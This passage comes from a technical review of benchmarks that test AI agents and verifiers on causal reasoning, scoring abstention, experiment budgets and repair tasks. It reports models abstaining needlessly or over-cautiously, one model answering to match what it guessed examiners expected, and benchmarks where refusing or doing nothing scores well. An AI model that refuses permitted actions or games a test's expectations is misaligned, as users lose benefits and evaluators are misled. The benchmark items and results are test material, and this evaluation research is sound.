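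With eight candidate causes, three of them true, 6.6 rows per experiment (the benchmark's median), and hypothetical prices of 0.1 and 1, the formula gives 10 × 9 × 0.1 + 6 × 6.6 × 1 = 48.6. By default, agents get five times that amount, which is 243 here.

The factor of five came from a trial run. A scripted procedure that screens the candidates and then tests each one found exactly the right causes in 79 of 300 attempts with the basic budget and in 296 with five times that budget. Evaluators who limit experiments should run a similar trial, because otherwise a low score might mean only that the budget was too small. One flaw is that the budget depends on k, so an agent that knew the formula would get a weak hint about how many causes to look for.

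A larger budget doesn't replace good experimental design, though. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget 125-fold, exact answers rose from 17% to 78%, but the agent mostly tested more candidates without holding the other variables fixed. In another comparison, capping the rows per purchase raised exact answers from 21% to 64%. The best cap was 7 rows, almost exactly the number a well-sized experiment required. The cap in effect set the sample size for the agent, so an evaluator who wants to test whether an agent can choose a sample size should leave out the cap.

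Causal Discovery Bench has no hidden variables, so its agents never need an experiment. A script that only adjusted for the observed variables got 296 of 300 answers right with the basic budget, while the experimental script needed five times that budget. In Rovai's adversarial regime, the records are never enough and experiments carry no penalty. To test whether a system can tell when it needs an experiment, an evaluator would have to mix both situations in one test and penalize experiments in both.

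### When the graph is wrong

CIVeX's guarantee depends on the committed graph, which Rovai calls the "trusted computing base". In the benchmark, the evaluator who wrote the equations also supplies the graph. Outside the benchmark, somebody has to draw the graph and may get it wrong.

Rovai tests one kind of error, in which the graph marks known confounders as hidden. CIVeX executed no harmful action in any version of this test:

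| Share of known confounders marked as hidden | Beneficial actions executed (share of all cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.4% | 2.28 |
| 25% | 32.4% | 2.28 |
| 50% | 17.9% | 1.84 |
| 100% | 17.9% | 1.84 |

The results probably come in two pairs because each case has only a few visible confounders. A quarter of two confounders rounds down to none, and marking even one as hidden makes the effect unidentifiable.

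This error can only make CIVeX more cautious. It removes a way of computing the effect, so the verdict moves from "execute" or "reject" to "experiment" or "abstain". The opposite error, leaving a real hidden confounder out of the graph, is dangerous because CIVeX then treats a biased estimate as the true effect.

The drug model, in which robustness (U) confounds the harmful drug (T) and the health score (Y), shows the difference. Suppose that CIVeX has 1,000 patient files and that a trial with 100 patients is available:

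| Committed graph | Estimate | Lower bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| U recorded and shown as a cause of T and Y | −1.0 from the files | −1.0 | Reject |
| U recorded but marked as hidden | −1.0 from the trial | −1.7 | Reject, after a trial |
| U unrecorded and marked as hidden | −1.0 from the trial | −1.7 | Reject, after a trial |
| U unrecorded and missing from the graph | +1.4 from the files | +1.2 | Execute |
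| U recorded, but with the arrow from T to U | +1.4 from the files | +1.2 | Execute |

(The trial's figures are what it would give on average.) The second row corresponds to Rovai's test, and the mistake leads only to an unnecessary trial. In the fourth row, CIVeX finds no confounder in the graph, takes the plain difference between treated and untreated patients, and gives a harmful drug to everyone. The chance of this false execution is close to 100%, not 5%, and more files would only make the certificate look more convincing. An arrow drawn backwards has the same effect, because CIVeX then treats robustness as a result of the drug and doesn't adjust for it.

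Rovai acknowledges that the test covers only one type of misspecification. An evaluator could test the dangerous type by deleting the two-headed arrows from the adversarial graphs and rerunning CIVeX. CIVeX would then adjust only for the visible confounders and would probably make false executions about as often as PolicyGate.

For real deployments, Rovai suggests getting the graph from experts, checking it against held-out experiments, and monitoring the data for changes. The experimental check would catch the mistake in the drug example. A trial with 100 patients would give about −1, with a standard error of about 0.4, while the files give +1.4, almost six standard errors away.

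CIVeX can also work with several candidate graphs. It executes an action only if the effect is identifiable under all of them and the lowest of the bounds is at least zero. An expert who isn't sure about a hidden confounder could submit one graph with it and one without, which would lead to an experiment or an abstention. Rovai evaluated CIVeX with only one graph at a time, so the benchmark doesn't show how well it works with several.

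An evaluator can give the system a description instead of a causal graph and let it work out the graph. In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues use stories that mention every causal link. Twelve language models recovered the links perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, but they differed widely in whether they could tell which effects were identifiable. So when a complete description exists, supplying the graph as well makes the task only slightly easier. The task is much harder when a system must find out for itself what influences what.

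### Questions that the records can't answer

Sometimes the system can't experiment. Liu and colleagues note that if a hidden cause affects a variable the agent can't change, the agent has no way to get that variable right, and an error there would not be its fault. In such cases, a fair test must accept "this can't be determined" as an answer.

In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues give credit for exactly that. The models get a story and a dataset and can't run experiments. If the requested effect isn't identifiable from the story's graph, the correct response is to abstain. The grading works like this:

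| | Model gives an answer | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Effect identifiable | Graded on accuracy | 0 |
| Effect not identifiable | 0 | 1 |

A numerical answer to an unanswerable question gets no credit, even if it happens to be close to the true effect, because the model had no valid way to arrive at it.

Unanswerable questions are scarce in real collections because researchers tend to publish studies of questions they could answer. In the sources that Leban and colleagues used to make their exam realistic, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so they set their generator to make 10% of the scenes unidentifiable. The correct response was to abstain on 16 of the 100 questions in the resulting exam, and on 56 of the 200 in a harder one.

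Without the answerable questions, a system that always abstained would get full marks. Including them also separates two opposite mistakes, giving unsupported answers and abstaining needlessly. On the harder exam, Leban and colleagues measured both among the questions on which a model either should have abstained or did abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an unsupported answer to 48% of them and abstained needlessly on 3%, while the figures for GPT-5.5 were 11% and 17%. On unanswerable questions alone, GPT-5.5 would have looked much better than Gemini, and nobody would have seen that it was too cautious. GPT-6 Astra made almost no mistakes of either kind.

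Most of the unsupported answers involved an instrument, a variable that influences the action and affects the outcome only through that action. In the story about irrigation and soil erosion, the instrument is the subsidy. We can use the subsidy to estimate irrigation's effect only on farms where the subsidy changed the decision to irrigate. Suppose these are 40% of all farms, and irrigation adds 2 tons of erosion per hectare there. The average effect over all farms is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6x, where x is the unknown effect on the other farms. This average is +0.8 tons per hectare if x is 0 but −1 if x is −3.

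Claude Opus 4.8 answered that the average effect was identifiable, assuming that effects were linear and additive. This assumption isn't in the story, but it would make the answer correct, because the effect would be 2 for every farm. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy might not identify the average effect, but chose the other answer because it guessed that the examiners would expect it. An evaluator can prevent some of these errors by stating which assumptions the system may use.

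Systems abstained needlessly most often when front-door adjustment would have worked despite a hidden confounder. On one such question, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA each abstained in all three attempts, while six other models always gave a number. GLM 5.3 treated the hidden variable as making the question unanswerable. A test's answerable questions should include cases like this, because otherwise a system could do well by abstaining whenever a story mentions something unobserved.

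When an action is already in use, the evaluator has to specify what happens after each verdict, because the action may continue if the system abstains. If the system declines to judge the drug, the doctors may keep prescribing as before, for an average health score of 6.5. If it rejects the drug and they stop, the average is 7.0. Rovai's scoring treats "abstain" and "reject" alike, which is reasonable when the action is a new index that nobody has added yet.

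## Scoring decisions and comparing systems

The scoring rule in Rovai's benchmark gives credit for declining to do harm, so a system that refuses every action earns 0.99 points per case under adversarial confounding, more than a third of the oracle's 2.76. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a system has done anything useful.

### The scoring rule and its break-even point

Rovai scores each decision by the size of the planted effect θ:

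$$u = \begin{cases} \lvert\theta\rvert - 0.05 & \text{carrying out a beneficial action} \\ -\lvert\theta\rvert - 0.05 & \text{carrying out a harmful action} \\ -0.3\,\lvert\theta\rvert & \text{refusing a beneficial action} \\ \lvert\theta\rvert & \text{refusing a harmful action} \end{cases}$$

The 0.05 is the cost of acting, and the 0.3 is the weight on a missed benefit. For effects of +1 and −1, the scores are:

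| Decision | Effect of +1 | Effect of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the action | +0.95 | −1.05 |
| Refuse | −0.30 | +1.00 |

Refusing does not change the outcome, so both entries in the bottom row would be 0 if the evaluator counted only such changes. The extra credit and penalty change how sure a system should be before it acts.

Let p be the probability that an action of size 1 is beneficial. Carrying it out scores 0.95p − 1.05(1 − p) = 2p − 1.05 on average, and refusing scores −0.3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 1.3p. Carrying it out is better if 3.3p > 2.05, which means p > 0.62. For an effect of any size, with c for the cost and w for the weight on missed benefits, the break-even probability is

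$$p^* = \frac{2 + c/\lvert\theta\rvert}{3 + w}$$

At the benchmark's typical effect size of 2.8, this value is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at an effect size of 0.1, because the cost then matters more. If only changes in the outcome counted, it would be 0.525 at an effect size of 1.

The rule is therefore mildly cautious. A false execution scores 2.05 points less than the right decision and a missed benefit scores 1.25 less, so one false execution counts as much as 1.6 missed benefits. Medical researchers use the same relationship to choose the weights. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* starts from p, the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating, and weights each unnecessary treatment by p/(1 − p). The weight is 1.6 when p is 62% and 19 when p is 95%.

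### A prompt that asks for more caution than the score rewards

Rovai also tested language models as verifiers. In the set-up that let them reason before answering, Rovai prompted them to carry out an action only if the lower confidence bound on its effect was at least zero. The prompt also included a warning that false executions are "heavily penalised" and the line "When in doubt, abstain."

Suppose a model is 80% sure that an action of size 1 would help. Under the scoring rule, acting averages 0.55 points and refusing averages −0.04, so the model should act. But most people reading that prompt would refuse. A low score could therefore mean either that the model reasons badly about confounding or that it followed its instructions.

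CIVeX is just as strict, since it also requires a 95% lower bound. This probably lowers its score only slightly. If its estimates have a standard error of about 0.15, as in the database-index example, few actions with effects near 3 will fall between 62% and 95% certainty. A language model's certainty could easily fall in that range if it is unsure whether the graph permits an estimate at all.

An evaluator can avoid the conflict by stating the break-even point. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for factual questions. The prompt gives a threshold τ, and a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ, and an abstention 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong answer −0.85.

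However, models don't follow such rules closely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at an instructed threshold of only 10%. It also cites Kim and Jung, who found that an instruction to abstain affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), when the prompt set no threshold, Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the prompt did set one, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

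The prompt for Rovai's language models included the sentence "When in doubt, abstain" but not the scoring weights. That sentence may have influenced the models more than stating the weights would have. Running the same cases without the sentence would measure its effect.

### What the moderate cases can't distinguish

The language models received the committed graph and a summary of the records, including the raw association and an adjusted estimate with its confidence interval. Their main task was to notice when the graph made the estimate unusable. Rovai used Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced, and also ran Opus in a set-up that allowed only a one-word verdict.

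The table gives the main results. "Gain" is a method's position on a scale from refusing everything (0%) to the oracle (100%), calculated from Rovai's average scores.

| Method | Moderate: score | Moderate: gain | Adversarial: false executions | Adversarial: correct executions | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.90 | 100% | 0% | 54.5% | 2.76 | 100% |
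| CIVeX | 2.29 | 59% | 0% | 39.4% | 2.23 | 70% |
| Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.08 | 44% | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.82 | 47% |
| Opus, with reasoning | 2.28 | 58% | 0% | 20.0% | 1.65 | 37% |
| Opus, one word | 1.87 | 30% | 10.2% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 33% |
| Refuse everything | 1.43 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |
| Carry out everything | −0.64 | −141% | 45.5% | 54.5% | −0.03 | −58% |
| PolicyGate | 2.90 | 100% | 28.3% | 6.9% | −0.27 | −71% |

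Under moderate confounding, PolicyGate scores the same as the oracle, so a perfect score there is not evidence of causal reasoning. CIVeX's causal reasoning even lowers its score, by 0.61 points per case, because it allows for hidden confounders too weak to change any decision. Someone who saw only the moderate results would reasonably choose PolicyGate.

In the adversarial cases, a user would do much better by refusing everything than by using PolicyGate. Averaging the two regimes would hide this and make PolicyGate look mildly useful, since it averages about 1.49 points over all 1,890 cases, while refusing everything averages 1.23.

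Which method scores higher on average also depends on the mixture of cases. PolicyGate beats CIVeX if fewer than about 20% of the cases are adversarial. Nobody knows what percentage is adversarial in real software operations, so an evaluator should report results for each regime separately and let users weight them by their own estimate.

### Measuring from the floor instead of from zero

Rovai reports that CIVeX reaches 81% of the oracle's utility under adversarial confounding. That is 2.23/2.76, but on the same scale refusing everything reaches 36%. Measured from the abstention floor, CIVeX's result is

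$$\frac{2.23 - 0.99}{2.76 - 0.99} = 70\%$$

For a method that makes no false executions, this figure is roughly the share of the available benefit that the method captures. CIVeX carries out 72% of the beneficial actions and Opus with reasoning carries out 37%, close to their gains of 70% and 37%.

Subtracting the score for refusing everything matters more for the weaker systems. Rovai describes Opus's adversarial score as 74% of CIVeX's, but Opus gains only 0.66 points over refusing everything, which is 53% of CIVeX's gain of 1.24. The subtraction can also change a comparison between regimes. CIVeX achieves about the same share of the oracle's score in both regimes (79% and 81%), but its gain over refusing everything is clearly larger in the adversarial regime.

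The two reasoning set-ups have adversarial results for five random seeds, while the other methods have seven, because Rovai's budget for model calls ran out. The percentages of 47% and 37% therefore compare scores from five seeds with a floor and an oracle from seven. This mismatch is probably harmless, because a separate five-seed run by Rovai gave a floor of 0.98 and an oracle score of 2.75, which would change each percentage by less than one point. Recomputing every method's score on the five shared seeds would remove the mismatch.

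Tests of AI agents often reward inaction by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent passes them by leaving the database alone. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

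### When the scale itself is unreliable

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses the same kind of scale for an inventory task in which hidden events, such as port congestion, affect 26 weeks of orders. The floor is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign. In one episode, costs were $9,101 under the rule, $6,932 under the reference policy and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5, so the model scored (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

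Two of the four models scored below the floor on average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at −0.23 and Grok 4.5 at −0.13. DeepSeek still beat the simple rule in 28 of 50 episodes, so its average loss must have been larger than its average gain. Reporting only the number of wins would have made DeepSeek look better than the rule.

The ratio is unreliable when the floor and the reference are close together. Deb and Krishnan excluded one episode in which the simple rule beat the reference, and flagged three more in which the gap was under $700. Averaging such ratios can mislead. Suppose a system gains $1,000 of a possible $2,000 in one episode and loses $100 in another where it could have gained $100. The ratios are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, although the system gained $900 overall. Dividing total gains by total possible gains avoids this problem and gives $900 out of $2,100, or 43%.

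The meaning of a score also depends on what information the policy at the top of the scale has. Rovai's oracle is given the planted effect, which no real system could know. Deb and Krishnan's reference policy is given the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, but it gets the same weekly observations as the models, so when a model scores below it, the gap comes mostly from poor use of the evidence.

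A similar reference for Rovai's adversarial cases would probably score close to CIVeX. About 54.5% of those actions are beneficial, below the break-even point of 61%, so a system with no usable evidence about a case should refuse. CIVeX does refuse in such cases, and it seems to miss beneficial actions mainly where no safe experiment exists. Most of its missing 30% would then be due to a lack of information rather than bad decisions. A lack of information can't explain most of the language models' shortfall, because they could have requested the same experiments.

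### A rule under which harmful repairs cost nothing

In the repair part of ACED, Chen and colleagues measure a recommended repair by the share of the reference repair's improvement that it recovers:

$$B = \max\left(0,\ \frac{J_{\text{agent}} - J_{\text{none}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{none}}}\right)$$

Each J is the average true objective after the agent's repair, after the reference repair or with no repair. A repair passes if B is at least 0.9. To be accepted, the agent must also explain the fault accurately enough.

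This score differs from the floor-to-oracle scale only in the maximum, which gives harmful repairs the same zero as inaction. In the greenhouse world, the right irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams, and a repair has to reach about 1,005 grams to pass. An agent that lowers the yield to 400 grams scores zero, as does one that recommends nothing.

An agent under this rule should always recommend something, because even a 1% chance of a successful repair is worth taking. The break-even probability is therefore zero, compared with 62% under Rovai's rule. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how often an agent can find a repair, but the scores don't measure how much damage the failed repairs would do. GPT-6 Astra's repairs fail in about 47% of the worlds, and the published rates don't show whether those repairs were useless, slightly too weak or destructive.

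Chen and colleagues could find out without rerunning any agents, because their simulator can evaluate every recommendation. It would be enough to publish both the ratio without the maximum and the share of recommendations that make the system worse.

### Reporting harm and missed benefit separately

Any single score combines errors that matter differently to different users. In the adversarial regime, Opus scores almost the same with reasoning (1.65) as with one-word answers (1.57). It never did harm when it reasoned, but it missed almost two thirds of the beneficial actions. When it gave one-word answers, it did harm in one case in ten, even though its accuracy was higher (75% against 65%).

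The choice between Sonnet and Opus also depends on the user. In the same 600 adversarial cases, Sonnet carried out about 48 more beneficial actions than Opus but also six harmful ones. If all effects are about the same size, Opus is the better choice only for someone who thinks one harmful action is worse than eight missed beneficial ones, and who would therefore want to be at least 89% sure that an action is beneficial before taking it.

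The rate of false executions also depends on whether it is calculated over all cases or only over the actions a system carries out. A classifier that uses only action names made false executions in 8.8% of the adversarial cases, slightly fewer than Opus with one-word answers (10.2%). But it made fewer because it acted in only 16.7% of cases, and 53% of the actions it carried out were harmful, compared with 21% for Opus. Rovai recommends reporting both rates whenever a method often abstains.

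Both rates depend on how many harmful cases the evaluator included. The one-word set-up carried out 22% of the harmful actions and 72% of the beneficial ones. If only 5% of proposals were harmful and these percentages stayed the same, false executions would fall to about 1% of cases and 1.6% of executed actions. Publishing both percentages lets readers recalculate the risk for another setting.

An evaluator should also separate refusals by type, with different counts for beneficial actions rejected, beneficial actions left undecided, and requests for experiments. Answering "this action does harm" gets the same score as answering "the effect can't be determined", but the first is a factual claim that may be wrong. If a system rejects a database index that would help, it has misjudged the index's effect. A system that abstains may be right that the records weren't enough to determine the effect.

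### What zero errors can establish

CIVeX made no false executions in 1,890 cases. If its true false-execution rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^1890. This chance falls to 5% at r = 0.16%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of cases, and call it the rule of three.

The limit is looser for rates based on fewer actions. About 910 of the 1,890 actions were harmful, so CIVeX might execute up to 0.33% of harmful actions. It executed about 640 actions, so up to 0.47% of the actions it executes might be harmful.

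These limits assume the cases are independent. If the cases in a seed share something that affects the result, 1,890 cases contain less information than the same number of independent cases would. Rovai therefore also gives a limit based on the seven seeds, 3/7 = 43%. The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, and the exact calculation gives 35%. The seed-based limit applies to how often a new batch would contain at least one false execution, not to the share of harmful decisions.

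The right limit for individual decisions depends on how similar the cases within a seed are. If the correlation between them is 0.01, the usual correction for grouped data reduces the 1,890 cases to the equivalent of about 510 independent ones and raises the limit to 0.6%. If the correlation is 0.1, the limit is about 4%. Rovai's generator draws each case independently, so the 0.16% limit is probably fair for more cases from the same generator. For a new family of operations, the relevant sample is the six families tested, and those share one causal structure.

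Rovai also reports results under a stricter standard, which disqualifies a method if it makes even one false execution on any seed. In the paper's table for the adversarial regime, both CIVeX and Opus with reasoning beat the abstention floor under this standard, at least on the five seeds Opus was run on. The text nevertheless describes CIVeX as the only method besides the oracle to do so. The standard also becomes harder to pass as the number of cases grows. A system with a true false-execution rate of one in a thousand has a 55% chance of passing with 600 cases and a 43% chance with 840.

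Small samples also limit ordinary comparisons. Rovai compares methods seed by seed with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods. With seven seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.016. The comparison between CIVeX and the reasoning models in the adversarial regime has only five seeds, which raises that minimum to 0.063, so the result couldn't be significant at the usual 5% level even if CIVeX won on every seed. Comparing their decisions on the 600 shared cases would be much more informative.

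*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual bell-curve error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. ACED's evaluation set has 54 worlds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one repair accepted. The usual formula puts its true acceptance rate between −2% and 5%, but a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.05% to 10%. The usual formula would also give CIVeX's zero errors an error bar of zero width.

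### Running the same agent again

An agent can also get different results on the same cases. Chen and colleagues ran their three leading models three times each on the 54 worlds, with these acceptance rates:

| Model | First run | Second run | Third run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 22% | 31% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 17% | 19% | 17% |

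After one run, Sol would have ranked first, but judged by its second run alone, it would have seemed closer to Opus than to Astra.

Sol's drop from 43% to 22% between two runs in the same set-up is surprisingly large (p = 0.003 in a paired test on the 54 worlds). With several such comparisons, one drop this large could be due to chance, but something may also have differed between the runs, such as the provider's service. If so, intervals that treat the worlds as independent would also be too narrow for comparisons between models.

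Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of variation by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, didn't remove the differences. With 54 tasks instead of 500, this random variation would be about three times as large.

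Repeating runs in the same worlds is not a substitute for testing an agent in more worlds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time across 54 worlds. If it has a 50% chance of success in every world, three runs per world reduce the standard error from 6.8 percentage points to 3.9. If it always succeeds in half of the worlds and always fails in the rest, all three runs in a world give the same result, and the standard error for new worlds stays at 6.8 points.

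The average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 53% at least once in five attempts, but only 16% all five times. For harmful actions, the chance of at least one failure matters most. A verifier that refuses a particular harmful action 90% of the time has a 41% chance of letting it through at least once in five independent attempts.

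### The baselines every test needs

Six simple baselines make a score interpretable. The scores in the table are for Rovai's adversarial regime:

| Baseline | Score | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.76 | The highest attainable score, and errors in the answer key |
| Refuse everything | 0.99 | Credit for caution alone |
| Carry out everything | −0.03 | A test with too few harmful actions |
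| Follow the association | −0.27 | Confounding too weak to change decisions |
| Reverse the association | about 1.2 | A trap that always works the same way |
| Standard causal estimator | 0.99 | An AI system that adds nothing to a routine analysis |

Rovai includes all of these simple rules except the reversed rule, whose score can be calculated from PolicyGate's results. The reversed rule beats refusing everything, so it would be a stricter floor, and CIVeX's gain over it is about 66%. In the moderate regime, PolicyGate is the best simple rule and matches the oracle's score, so no system could show an improvement on that scale.

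A baseline adds little to a comparison if it makes the same decisions as another. Of the 14 methods in Rovai's adversarial table, four refuse every action and three carry out every action. The causal estimator is one of the four that refuse, because it adjusts for recorded confounders only if the graph permits it. It would be useful to add an estimator that adjusts for the recorded confounders and ignores the warning about hidden ones, as a careless analyst might.

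A baseline can also fail for uninteresting reasons. Another of the four baselines acts if the raw association is positive and its lower confidence bound is above zero. It never acts, even in the moderate regime, where PolicyGate uses the association to get every case right. Rovai attributes this to an unstable bound with only 25 cases per family and seed. That explanation is hard to understand if the bound is computed from the records within each case, because with associations of about 3 it should be well above zero. The code may contain a mistake, and an evaluator should investigate any simple method that does so much worse than expected.

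For agents that run experiments, the baseline is a scripted investigation instead of a standard estimator. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* compares language models with PC, an established algorithm that infers causal graphs from patterns of statistical independence, and with random guesses about the graph. It warns that scores close to those of random guessing are not evidence of reliable causal discovery.

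Chen and colleagues' scripted baseline ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose. It repaired 52.8% of all 540 ACED worlds, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for a script that tried random controls and doses. The comparison isn't quite even, since the scripts keep all their data in memory while the agents rely on notes and code. The correlation script repaired none of the worlds with two independent causes or a hidden subtype, but Opus did little better, repairing 2% of the first kind and none of the second.

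## Running AI agents and tracing where their decisions fail

A score doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have tested the wrong controls, misread a result, or found a working repair and then recommended something else. An evaluator who wrote the SCM can distinguish these failures because the equations give the true effect of every experiment the agent ran and of its final recommendation.

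### Repairing a failing system

Chen and colleagues traced twelve language models this way in October 2026, using the repair part of ACED. Each world is a production process in one of ten fields, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, and something has lowered its output. The agent reads a situation report that lists the controls and signals, their usual levels and when the loss began. On each turn it can measure 400 units as they currently run, change any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, run Python code on the data so far, or submit its answer.

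The agent has to submit a repair and an explanation of the fault. The repair must recover at least 90% of the reference repair's improvement. In the explanation, the agent names a signal that tracks the hidden cause (the marker), lists the misleading signals, which correlate with the outcome without causing it, and gives the direction in which each lever (a control that acts on the cause itself) works. Chen and colleagues average the scores for these three items and require at least 0.8. In a world with one lever, an agent with the wrong marker scores at most 2/3, so it always fails. An agent with the right marker and direction needs only a 40% overlap with the true list of misleading signals.

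Each world has one of nine causal structures, and in each structure a different repair that someone might pick from correlations alone fails. The table shows the percentage of worlds that each of three models repaired, whether or not it explained the fault correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 worlds per structure, while the two GPT-6 models each attempted six worlds per structure, three times per world.

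| Structure | What a working repair requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Acting on an upstream setting, though a confounded variable looks causal | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | Comparing experiments, because a filter distorts the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | Moving a lever against the correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
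| Instrument only | Finding the one setting that reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | Ignoring a control that changes only the reported outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Finding a dose between the extremes | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Repairing two independent faults | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Synergy pair | Combining two controls that do little alone | 3% | 61% | 50% |
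| Hidden subtype | Treating subgroups differently and repairing a second fault | 0% | 6% | 0% |

For the GPT-6 models, 6% is one success in 18 attempts, so small differences between rows mean little.

When the explanation must also pass, Astra averages 43% on the 54 evaluation worlds, Sol 32% and Opus 17%, as reported earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

The agents fail in almost all worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. In three of its 60 hidden-subtype worlds, Opus wrote the right policy for the subgroups but left out the repair for the second fault each time. The GPT-6 models repaired more than half of the synergy worlds, so they can evidently find and combine two controls. They may fail on competing causes because the first repair already brings a visible improvement. In a synergy world, neither control does much alone, so the agent has a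 reason to keep looking. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could test it by telling the agent that there are two faults.

### How far the investigations got

Chen and colleagues checked whether each attempt reached five milestones. The simulator can grade any combination of controls, so they could check whether each experiment would have passed as the final recommendation. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of the 54 worlds in which the model reached each milestone on its first run.

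| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
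| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 43% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

Astra and Sol nearly always find a lever and the right direction to move it, but in about half of the worlds they never run a combination that works. Their failed answers most often lack a second control or the right dose. Every model fails on two of the structures, which account for 12 of the 54 worlds and almost half of Astra's failures.

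Opus loses more at the start, when it chooses which controls to test. An agent that used its 15 experiments to test 15 of the 25 controls at random, one at a time, would test the lever in 60% of one-lever worlds. Opus tested it in 59%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Opus also uses experiments to try doses and combinations, and a lever counts as tested only if the agent changes nothing else at the same time. Still, its choice of controls doesn't look much better than chance.

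Finding the lever doesn't guarantee a working repair, though. Qwen3.8-27B tested a lever more often than Opus did but ran a working repair less than half as often.

Once agents had run a working repair, they recommended it in 95% of cases. Sol also recommended working repairs in at least three worlds where it had never tried one, perhaps by estimating a dose between two it had tested.

When their repairs worked in these first runs, Astra and Sol also explained the fault adequately more than 80% of the time, and Opus did so 43% of the time. For someone who only needs the system fixed, the repair rate is therefore the more relevant comparison. Opus is closer to Astra on that measure (38% for Opus and 53% for Astra over three runs) than on acceptance rate.

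### A script that ties with the best agent

The correlation script from the previous section repaired 51% of the evaluation worlds, and Astra repaired 53%. A second script, which uses a causal-discovery algorithm to infer a graph from the data before testing anything, repaired 46%, and neither script explains the fault well.

Ranking controls by correlation works even in worlds designed to make correlations misleading, because the script uses correlations only to decide what to test. It then tries each of the top three controls in both directions, so a correlation with the wrong sign wastes an experiment but does no other harm. Excluding competing causes and hidden subtypes, where the script also fails, its success rate works out at about 66%, and Astra's is 67%.

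This limits what a good repair score can show. The script avoids confounding by experimenting, without reasoning about it, and an agent could do the same. ACED's repair worlds mainly test whether an agent can search efficiently with experiments. They are a weaker test of whether it would notice a hidden confounder in records it had to rely on.

The script does have a better memory. On each turn, an agent sees only the situation report, the latest result and its own notes from the turn before, though it can also load the stored data with code. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues reran five models with the full conversation on every turn:

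| Model | Repaired: notes only | Repaired: full history | Accepted: notes only | Accepted: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 65% | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 52% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 52% | 17% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 33% | 4% | 19% |

Astra's gain is still 12 to 13 points when measured against the average of its three ordinary runs. With its full history, Astra repairs clearly more worlds than the script, so some of its apparent weakness at investigating came from lost information. Opus also repaired more worlds, but its combined score hardly improved, so its trouble with explanations doesn't seem to come from forgetting. Doubling the number of experiments raised that score more.

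### When the question names the comparison

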